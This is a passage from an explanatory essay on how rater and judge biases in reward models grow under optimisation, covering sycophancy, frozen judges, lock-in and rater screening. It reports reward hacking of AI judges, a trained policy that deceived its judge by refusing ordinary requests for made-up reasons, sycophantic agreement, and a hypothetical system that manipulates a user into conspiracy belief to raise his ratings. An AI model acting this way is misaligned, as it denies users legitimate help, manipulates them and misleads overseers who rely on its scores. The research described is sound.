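The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had scored higher. Part of this result follows automatically, since the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the researchers had measured the gap on answers written under instructions to agree or correct, and it still predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall when another model wrote answers without those instructions.

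It is unclear what the gap measures, because a model told to support the user may also write more warmly or hedge less, and a reward model could be rewarding that style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not control for length or sentiment. They also had no access to the raters behind the reward models, so their experiment tests only how the reward affects the model's behaviour. How the raters affect the reward is covered only by the theorems.

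In one further reported comparison, a public model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This fits the theory less well than it seems to, because the gap favoured correction on most prompts. The overall rise in sycophancy therefore needs some further explanation, such as larger effects on the remaining prompts or a different reward model in that checkpoint's training.

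### When optimisation makes a bias smaller

The formulas are symmetrical, so if the panel had preferred hedged answers 60% of the time, the gap would be −0.405. The share of confident answers would then fall from 30% to 22% at β = 1 and to 5% at β = 5. As β increased, a policy that had been too confident would improve at first but eventually hedge nearly everything.

But a fall in the behaviour does not show that the judge is unbiased. Suppose hedged answers have better content, worth 0.6 in log odds, while raters still give confident wording its undeserved 0.405. The judge's gap is then −0.195. At β = 5, confident answers drop from 30% to 14%, whereas an unbiased judge would have brought them down to 2%. Optimisation has therefore reduced the bias compared with the starting policy, but the raters' bias has still done considerable damage compared with what a fair judge would have produced.

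*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 reduced one form, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's. But the selected answers were consistently more sycophantic than those chosen by a reward model that the researchers had adjusted to reduce sycophancy.

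### From the ideal optimum to actual training

The theorems assume infinitely many comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the exact optimum. More data would improve the fit but would not remove the amplification in the table, which occurs even with a perfect judge. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) draws the same distinction more generally, between errors that can shrink with more data and distortion caused by the objective itself.

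Real training may stop well short of the optimum. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), policies showed only about 17–23% of the bias measured in the reward models, though the two measurements may not be on the same scale. The optimum also depends on the algorithm. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that this leads to a different optimum from the exponential formula. Because of the division, a small wording bonus can have a large effect when the answers are otherwise equally good, much as it does in best-of-N.

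A training run can reinforce only the answers the model happens to produce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested the effect of this by training a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Before training, the researchers planted several kinds of worthless answer in the model at different rates and measured how often each judge wrongly accepted each kind. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product of planted rate and wrongful acceptance rate. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first flaw exploited in only 6 of those runs. Without planting, these answers were so rare that no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

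That resembles the small-β formula, where the base rate multiplies the gap. It also qualifies the last column of the table, because the ideal optimum raises a 1% habit to 37%, but if an answer is rare enough, a short run may hardly ever sample it. Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group, so GRPO gives it more influence. The parallel with hedging is loose, because these were errors on checkable problems rather than matters of taste.

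Optimisation against raters' preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. If it were, sycophancy should jump during preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each training stage. They used three sycophancy tests to compare each model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with the same model after preference training. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Changes across all nine ranged from a fall of 5.8 points to a rise of 7.2, and the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training.

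One of the largest increases came later, during a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where rewards were not supposed to come from preferences. The share of answers in which OLMo 3 echoed the user's opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that stage.

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably a secondary cause of sycophancy. Their results are strong evidence that this stage does not always make models more sycophantic, and Shapira and colleagues' theorems do not imply that it does. The results are a weaker test of the mechanism. Two of the model families were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the third with a related method. DPO aims at the same ideal optimum as training with a reward model, but nobody measured the preference tilt in each dataset and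 checked whether its sign predicted the change in sycophancy.

"Sycophancy" also covers behaviours that arise at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every pretrained model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer because a user objected was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every model that had been through later training. These two behaviours correspond roughly to the two kinds of prompt in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. The first would already be common in the starting policy before optimisation, while the second has to come from some stage of post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning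 as well as preference training.

A more direct test is to change the judge and keep the rest of the training the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a small Llama model and pairs of scoring instructions for an AI judge. One instruction in each pair emphasised a value such as empathy or social harmony, and the other suppressed it. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the instructions that emphasised the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that suppressed them. The team had chosen values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. The effect was modest, was measured in one model, and came from instructions rather than raters, but the difference in the judge did carry over to the trained model.

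OpenAI attributed the over-agreeableness of its 2025 GPT-4o update to putting too much weight on short-term user approval. This suggests that the effect can be larger in a commercial product.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A better judge might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that give a score directly with judges that first write out their reasoning. To control the comparison, they replaced human raters with a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they called the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores it gave to answers. They then used each small judge to train policies with GRPO, and had the gold-standard judge score the results. By default they applied no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so little besides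 the length of training limited how far a policy could move.

Policies trained with non-reasoning judges mostly reached the maximum score from their training judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it. Policies trained with the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges received very high scores from both their training judge and the gold-standard judge.

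Conventional testing would not have predicted this. The next table shows how closely each judge agrees with the gold-standard judge on a fixed set of answers, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Gold-standard judge's scores for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a written marking guide | 89.7 | collapsed |
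| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | very high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | very high |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. A fixed test set contains few of the answers that a policy learns to produce when it is trained for hundreds of steps to score well with one judge.

Liu and colleagues read the strongest policy's answers and found that it had learned to get high scores by deceiving the judge. It refused ordinary requests for made-up reasons and added text endorsing the refusal. They checked more than 100 answers by hand and saw this strategy throughout. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against it did not help. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. There, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which placed the model above Gemini 2.5.

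Training with the reasoning judges thus taught the policy to exploit a weakness in the gold-standard judge that policies trained with simpler judges never found. Training the reasoning judges on the gold-standard judge's written reasoning seems to have been essential, because policies trained with reasoning judges that lacked this training collapsed like those trained with simpler judges. A plausible explanation is that a judge that copies the gold-standard judge more closely also copies more of its blind spots, so a policy that satisfies the copy also satisfies the original for the same bad reasons.

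A model produced all the labels in this study, so it offers no evidence about how human biases grow under optimisation. A person who asked for an essay and got a refusal would presumably not have scored the refusal 9. But human raters have blind spots too, and if reasoning makes a judge copy those raters more faithfully, a policy could learn to exploit their blind spots while every automated score keeps rising.

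## In what sense is the judge frozen?

Without retraining, a judge keeps its 0.405 bonus for confident wording. How much this matters depends on what changes around the judge. New models write different answers, which the judge may score less accurately. Raters may revise their idea of a good answer, and people in general may come to value different things. Critics call the judge "frozen" in all three cases, but the evidence is much better for changing answers than for changing values.

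### Judging newer models' answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges trained on weaker models' answers can still judge the answers of stronger ones. They used olympiad-style maths problems and multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to philosophy, with answers from open models released between June 2024 and March 2025. The weaker models solved 17–26% of the maths problems on a single try and the stronger ones 42–50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so judges could not rely on differences in style between models. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

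The researchers fine-tuned three language models to judge maths answers, using three methods for each model. All nine judges were trained on weaker models' answers, and all did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers instead did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the losses were 0.1 to 1.8 points and the gains from retraining were 1.3 to 4.4 points.

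Not all of the loss comes from the judges' training answers going out of date. Before any judge training, the same three language models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the stronger models' maths answers than on the weaker models'. They had no training answers to age, so the stronger models' mistakes were presumably harder to spot. Four of the nine trained judges lost less than their untrained versions. The gain from retraining is better evidence of ageing, because it compares two judges on the same answers. "Weaker" and "stronger" are only rough substitutes for "older" and "newer", since the stronger group includes a model released a month before one of the weaker ones.

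New questions hurt the judges' performance more than new answers did. Most judges did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on maths questions absent from their training, even when the answers came from the same models. Some of that gap may exist because the judges had memorised the correct answers to their training questions.

Every question in this study has a right answer, and the judges were instructed to ignore style. The study therefore measures how a judge's accuracy changes over time, rather than whether its preferences still match the raters'. A judge could lose five points on olympiad problems and still reward confident wording as much as raters want, or it could stay as accurate as before while the raters' preferences moved away from its own.

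### The case for leaving a judge alone

A developer comparing this year's model with last year's has a good reason to keep the judge unchanged. If the judge changes, the scores can change even when the models haven't.

A fixed judge compares two models fairly only if it makes the same errors on both models' answers. The maths results show that a judge can become less accurate as models improve. A judge with a 0.405 bonus would also score the new model higher if the only change were less hedging.

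The developer could instead keep the old model's answers and rescore them with a new judge. Singh and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging. On the weaker models' maths answers, judges trained on stronger answers scored between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above judges trained on the weaker answers. Two judges with the same accuracy can disagree about many individual pairs, so the developer would need to run both on the same answers before comparing old scores with new ones.

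### Raters who change their criteria while grading

Raters' standards can shift within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks, some of them AI judges. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to evaluate how well a model had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets, and they thought aloud as they worked.

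Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Others could not decide whether the model should be allowed to take "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

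Some of this drift is learning, since people notice faults they could not have listed in advance. Relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it looks more like lowering the standard. Either way, a judge trained on the whole session would learn a mixture of early and late standards, which may match nobody's final view. The change can also be missing from the grades, as when one participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

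The study was small, and its participants were experienced developers who could set their own criteria, unlike paid raters following a company's instructions. It did not measure whether a preference such as that for confident wording grows or shrinks with exposure. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on which outputs people happened to read. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of assignments.

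An AI judge that follows written criteria can be updated quickly, but the resulting judge may be crude. In one test, Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen only 16 graded outputs for each of two tasks. The checks it selected for product descriptions caught 73% of the bad ones but also rejected 39% of the good ones. The checks for information extracted from medical conversations caught 33% of the bad outputs and rejected 10% of the good ones.

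### How often developers retrain, and what it costs

Developers can retrain a frozen judge. Anthropic described doing so in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where its crowdworkers compared answers from the best model it had trained so far. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a typical weekly cycle, in which crowdworkers interact with each new model and supply new comparisons. It is hard to find public figures for how often developers retrain the judges for the newest commercial models, or how much it costs.

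*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated retraining effective but "expensive and time-consuming". The expense is partly human labour and partly computation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a version in which each round trains a new reward model and policy from the original starting point, using all the comparisons collected so far. If a developer splits a fixed number of comparisons into k equal rounds, the first round uses 1/k of the data, the second 2/k, and so on up to all of it. Total training is then (k + 1)/2 times that of a single run on all the data, or 5.5 times for ten rounds. Shorter rounds give better results, but the paper describes the computation as "onerous" and proposes updating the existing models as each batch of comparisons arrives.

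However, updating an existing judge may not fully replace retraining. Singh and colleagues further trained maths judges, originally trained on weaker models' answers, on stronger models' answers for about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for a full run. The next table gives each judge's accuracy on the stronger models' answers.

| Language model | Trained on weaker answers only | Then updated on stronger answers | Trained on stronger answers only |
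|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral, 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral, 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training from scratch largely disappears for the two Mistral-family models, but this conflicts with their own accuracy scores. The update made almost no difference to those two models' accuracy, and all three updated judges remained about four points behind the ones trained from scratch.

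A refresh can also preserve old preferences if the developer keeps the old data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Meta started Llama 2's training with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. Suppose raters' preference for confident wording has fallen from 60% to 45%, and a developer adds new comparisons to an equal number of old ones. The pooled preference is then 52.5%, so the judge still gives confident wording a bonus of 0.10, although current raters prefer hedging. The developer would need twice as many new comparisons as old ones just to bring the bonus to zero.

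Optimisation also makes the new comparisons less informative. Anthropic's paper raises the concern that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, which would limit the variety of data collected from it. In the running example, a policy that initially gives confident answers 30% of the time gives them 96% of the time under strong optimisation pressure. If the developer pairs its answers at random, the proportion of pairs with one hedged and one confident answer drops from 42% to 8%. Raters who now prefer hedging could rarely show it unless the developer deliberately generated hedged answers for them to compare.

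Retraining the judge every week can keep it up to date with new answers while leaving the panel's preferences unchanged. Some research on retraining has this limit by design. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a large reward model instead of people to supply the labels in each round, so the preferences behind the labels cannot change when the answers do.

Checking whether a known preference has shifted costs far less than retraining. If the true rate of that preference has fallen from 60% to 45%, about 170 independent comparisons from each period would give a roughly 80% chance of detecting the change.

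### Is a retrained judge only a newer snapshot?

Spizzirri rejects retraining as a full answer, arguing that each cycle replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". The argument combines three older philosophical problems, including David Hume's point that facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. A rater's click may express a moral conviction, a whim or a misreading, and all three look the same in the data. This is true, but it applies equally to new labels, so it isn't a reason to think that judges get worse with age.

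Another argument draws on Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as justice and mercy have no common scale. A reward model still scores every answer on one scale, so when a panel is divided, it averages away a real disagreement. But a person who has to pick one of two answers must also resolve the conflict. Spizzirri accepts that the alternative the paper recommends would face the same difficulty.

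Only the remaining problem depends on time. Spizzirri argues that AI systems change the world in ways that alter what value words mean. For example, a developer might train a system to be "transparent", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either that the explanations are clear or that they are accurate, a distinction earlier raters had no reason to make. Spizzirri thinks new labels will not solve this, because raters will express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

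That last claim is too strong. Shankar and colleagues' participants came up with new criteria within 40 minutes of reading outputs, and a developer can add a new distinction to the raters' instructions. If raters cannot tell a faithful explanation from an invented one, they lack information that new concepts alone would not give them. But Spizzirri is right about the period between updates, when a judge trained before anyone drew the distinction will keep rewarding clear explanations whether or not they are faithful.

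Spizzirri also concedes that frequent retraining can keep the gap tolerable and that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a narrow task and outside monitoring. A judge that only grades finished models fits this description fairly well, but one whose scores train an autonomous agent does not. The practical issue for any particular judge is how quickly the gap grows between updates, which Spizzirri does not estimate. The paper's main empirical support is a finding that models with tools and autonomy misbehave more than ordinary tests predict. This shows the effect of a new situation, which can occur without any change in anyone's values.

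Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values keep developing through interaction with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that these values could drift away from human ones or be manipulated, and that the standards used to monitor them could themselves become fixed.

### Lock-in requires a system that keeps learning

A frozen judge falls behind when people's views change. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that people's views stop changing. They define "lock-in" as a state in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

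In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number, and each person keeps receiving new, noisy measurements of it. The AI learns from each person's belief with weight λ₁, and each person learns from the AI's belief with weight λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its belief already includes theirs, so the group repeatedly counts the same evidence.

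To see what this does, follow one unit of confidence in the AI's belief. Each of the N − 1 people adopts λ₂ of it, and the AI then learns back λ₁ of what each person adopted. One round trip turns the unit into

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this product is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors overwhelm later measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the true value, but is certain to do so if the product is below 1. With 100 people, two weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

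This result depends heavily on the large number of people. If the AI averages their beliefs, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI can learn independently of people.

A frozen judge no longer learns from people, so its λ₁ is zero, which makes the whole product zero. This kind of lock-in comes from retraining a system on people's opinions without allowing for its influence on them, so a frozen judge can't cause it. It could still help spread its bias, much as the biased network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment shifted people's judgements of faces, but it would not learn the bias back from them in a stronger form.

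Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a topic from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert whose views, unknown to the others, came from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The copies were told how much to trust the expert and received no new facts. The simulations therefore show that the loop can make opinions converge, but not that people behave this way.

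The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT from a public dataset called WildChat. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety in these value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version. A further analysis of the heaviest users, which controlled for who they were, found a negative effect on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

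This is weak evidence for lock-in. The concepts people mention to a chatbot are not the same as their beliefs, and a new version of the chatbot may change what people use it for. A fall in variety also doesn't show that anyone adopted a false belief or would resist giving it up. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

Their historical examples of entrenched beliefs include geocentrism, slavery and racism, all of which became entrenched without computers. This supports the reply that human institutions also preserve biases, often for much longer than a developer keeps one judge, so replacing people with software would not necessarily make a bias last longer. But an institution usually has members who disagree and can argue for change, whereas a single judge can shape every answer a popular model gives. Neither Qiu and colleagues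 nor Spizzirri measures whether a given bias lasts longer in software or in an institution.

### Asking people whom the system has influenced

Retraining assumes that new labels show what people want independently of the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when a system can change the people who evaluate it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who would at first rate this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then rates seeing more at +100.

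If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him gives a positive total by the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100). If it maximises only his original ratings, it does not convert him. But if Bob was already a believer when the developer collected those ratings, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will act to restore his interest if he loses it. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", which is the precise version of the complaint about a frozen judge.

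Periodic retraining may not help, because a person the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's past, present or possible preferences should count. Every rule either can encourage unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system at all. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. These are formal results and invented cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

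A rough calculation suggests how strongly a policy would have to influence raters for retraining to fail in the running example. Suppose that without AI, raters would now choose confident wording 45% of the time (−0.20 in log odds), and that reading a policy's answers moves their preference a fraction k of the way towards the policy's own habits. The developer collects new labels, trains a new judge on them alone, and optimises the same neutral starting policy at β = 5. If k is 0.1, the bonus for confident wording falls from 0.405 to 0.02 after one retraining and to −0.17 after two. If k is 0.3, the bonus rises to 0.47 and then 0.56, even though people would prefer hedging without the system's influence.

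Nobody knows the value of k for hedging. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, which a developer cannot observe in people who already use it. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, such as one using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Researchers could give one group hedged answers and another confident ones for several months, then have both groups compare the same pairs of answers. The size of any lasting difference would show how far a developer can trust new labels to correct an old judge.

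## Does choosing the raters carefully help?

Every time a developer trains or retrains an automated judge, it must choose whose verdicts to collect. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should study this choice experimentally before AI systems depend on it. Their main example is a training method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. If the person judges well, debate can correct their mistakes because an honest debater can point them out, but if they judge poorly, a debater can win by playing to their prejudices, and their biases grow. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, though they call this only an intuition.

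Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find or train "superjudges", based on results from forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved other forecasters' accuracy, and the improvement was still there a year or two later. But researchers can eventually check forecasts against events, and they have no similar check for judgments about which of two essays is better. They can test a method of picking judges only on questions with known answers, and then have to hope that the judges' skill carries over to other questions. Irving and Askell also warn that any method of selecting judges could introduce its own bias.

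### How developers have screened raters

Without an answer key, developers usually screen raters for agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* lists two standard criteria: agreement among raters on the same example and agreement with experts. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a further step in which researchers select labellers who perform well, for instance by agreeing often, as "super raters".

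OpenAI's screening of raters for InstructGPT is unusually well documented. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues compared the flags and rankings with their own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement, and looked for an average mark of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. The 75% cut-off was demanding, given that researchers on an earlier summarisation task had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

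OpenAI used the question about cultural groups in place of a demographic quota because it could not legally hire contractors on demographic grounds. Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered an anonymous survey. Of those 19, most lived in Southeast Asia or the United States, and three quarters were under 35.

Anthropic took a different approach in 2022. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents for six families of language models, Anthropic hired American crowdworkers and kept the most prolific ones, without filtering them by agreement. It mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to get more varied data. About 68% of these raters were white.

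Developers have disclosed much less since then. Chalkidis found no details of how OpenAI selected raters for any model after InstructGPT. Anthropic's later documents mention outside platforms that engage and manage its data workers. Google's first Gemini report mentions considering gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but it is unclear whether these include preference comparisons. The best-documented screening methods are therefore several years old and may not resemble current practice.

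### How a screen can strengthen a bias

Removing careless raters reduces noise, one cause of the exaggeration in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, but it does not necessarily reduce bias. Suppose one rater in five clicks at random and the others choose confident wording 60% of the time between equally good answers. Together they choose it 58% of the time, which gives confident wording a bonus of 0.32. If the developer removes the random clickers, the bonus rises to 0.405, because the noise had been hiding part of the preference. Screening is still worthwhile because the judge's reward for good content rises by a similar proportion.

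A screen does more harm if people who share a bias are more likely to pass it. Suppose 70% of applicants prefer confident wording and choose it 65% of the time, while the other 30% prefer hedging and choose confident wording 45% of the time. If everyone were hired, the panel would choose confident wording 59% of the time on average. If the screen passes 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, the first group makes up 81% of the panel and the average rises to 61.2%.

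The next table shows the trained policy that results from this panel and from some alternatives. It assumes that the judge copies its panel exactly, that the policy starts out giving confident answers 30% of the time, and that β is 5.

| Confidence-leaning applicants who pass | Hedge-leaning applicants who pass | Panel chooses confident wording | Judge's bonus | Trained policy's confident answers |
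|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 59.0% | 0.36 | 73% |
| 90% | 50% | 61.2% | 0.45 | 81% |
| 60% | 50% | 59.7% | 0.39 | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 56.3% | 0.25 | 60% |

In the second row, a shift of about two percentage points in the panel becomes a shift of eight points in the policy.

Pass rates could differ like this even if nobody designing the test thought about confident wording. Suppose the researchers choose the confidently worded answer 65% of the time when two answers are equally good. A confidence-leaning applicant, who also chooses it 65% of the time, would match the researchers on 54.5% of such pairs (0.65² + 0.35²). A hedge-leaning applicant, who chooses it 45% of the time, would match them on 48.5% (0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.55). If the test had about 110 such pairs and a pass mark that half of the hedge-leaning applicants reached, about 90% of the confidence-leaning ones would pass.

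A real test would probably have a much weaker effect, because many of its pairs would differ in quality. If only 20 of the 110 pairs were equally good, and both kinds of applicant agreed with the researchers on 75% of the rest, the pass rates would be about 60% and 50%. In that case, shown in the third row of the table, the policy's share of confident answers rises by only two or three points. If the researchers preferred hedging, the screen would have the opposite effect, as in the last row. Screening for agreement therefore moves the panel towards the researchers' taste, which may be better or worse than the applicants'.

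### What the InstructGPT panel shows

OpenAI also hired some raters from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened panel. This gives no evidence that screening made the panel more consistent. It doesn't show that screening made the panel less consistent either, because the two groups may have rated different answers.

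The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as strongly as the screened ones did, which suggests that the model is generally useful. However, InstructGPT won by such a wide margin that a small difference in taste between the two groups would hardly have changed the result.

Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out raters 69.6% of the time, so most of what the models learned applied to other members of the same workforce. A bias that the whole workforce shared would not lower the second figure, because the held-out raters' choices would reflect it too.

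In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same pool of people who trained it. Good results show that the model has learned to satisfy those people, but not that their judgements capture what matters. Evaluating the model with raters from another vendor would be a better test, and using raters recruited for a different outlook would be better still.

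### Experts, quotas and instructions

Expert raters can reduce the damage from a preference for confident wording even if they share it, because they see larger differences in content, so the wording changes fewer of their ratings. A lawyer, for example, can notice that a confident answer about tax law is wrong when most people would not. Irving and Askell mention evidence that subject expertise reduces bias. They also point out that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts, and that knowing a subject may be a different skill from judging arguments about it.

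How a developer combines experts' verdicts also matters. Suppose five raters judge each pair, each independently choosing confident wording 60% of the time, and the developer records only the majority's choice. The majority chooses confident wording 68% of the time, so a judge trained on those labels gives it a bonus of 0.77 instead of 0.405. The majority vote strengthens the reward for content to a similar degree, so the result is much like doubling β. At β = 5, the trained policy would give confident answers 95% of the time instead of 76%. The developer could avoid this by training on all five votes or by reducing the optimisation pressure.

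Demographic quotas help only if the chosen trait is associated with the bias. If confidence-leaning applicants are equally common among men and women, balancing the panel by gender leaves the panel at 59%. To bring it to 50%, the developer would need three hedge-leaning raters for every confidence-leaning one, and would have to test applicants for the preference itself. Testing each applicant on about 50 well-matched pairs would identify their type correctly roughly 92% of the time. That is feasible for one known bias, but the test would get longer with each bias added.

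Developers can also train raters to resist a known bias, though they may overcorrect. OpenAI instructed its InstructGPT raters to reward answers that showed "epistemic humility" by admitting uncertainty. The resulting model sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors that might affect it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters, following this instruction, favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

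They did not test that explanation by changing the instruction. If they are right, the direction of a bias can depend as much on what a developer tells its raters as on whom it hires. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same raters could therefore have produced quite different judges, depending on which instructions they were following.

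### Raters' beliefs and the labels they give

Some of the clearest evidence that raters' identities matter comes from research on offensive language. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which demographically and politically diverse participants rated how toxic posts were. The posts included anti-Black language, vulgar language, and African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Participants who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

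A developer who hired more of these participants would get a judge more lenient towards racist posts and harsher on a dialect. The researchers also found that the ratings of a popular automated toxicity detector reflected only some of the participants' beliefs and perspectives.

The studies found associations between raters' beliefs and their ratings, but did not train two judges on different panels and compare them. Toxicity is also more politically charged than most of what people ask chatbots about, and raters might differ much less over which summary of a meeting is better. But OpenAI screened applicants on this kind of sensitive material, by checking whether they flagged the same text as its researchers. If the researchers had misread a dialect as offensive, applicants who understood it better would have scored lower.

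Evidence about ordinary chatbot answers is less direct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied three collections of comparisons, and raters favoured agreeable answers more strongly in some than in others. But the collections also contained different prompts and answers, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap.

### Keeping raters separate

A developer can also avoid averaging its raters' judgments together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite several attempts to preserve disagreement. In one, Davani and colleagues found that models that keep individual raters' perspectives can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. In another, Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, in which a model learns to predict how each rater would judge an item, and the developer combines the predicted verdicts of a chosen "jury" of raters.

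In the worked example, an ordinary judge trained on all applicants would learn only that they choose confident wording 59% of the time on average. A judge that kept raters separate could learn that some choose it 65% of the time and others 45%. The developer could then give each type half the seats on the jury, for an average of 55%, or give the hedge-leaning raters three quarters of the seats, for an average of 50%. Changing the jury would require no new labels. The disagreement would also stay visible to anyone who wants to know whose preferences the judge represents.

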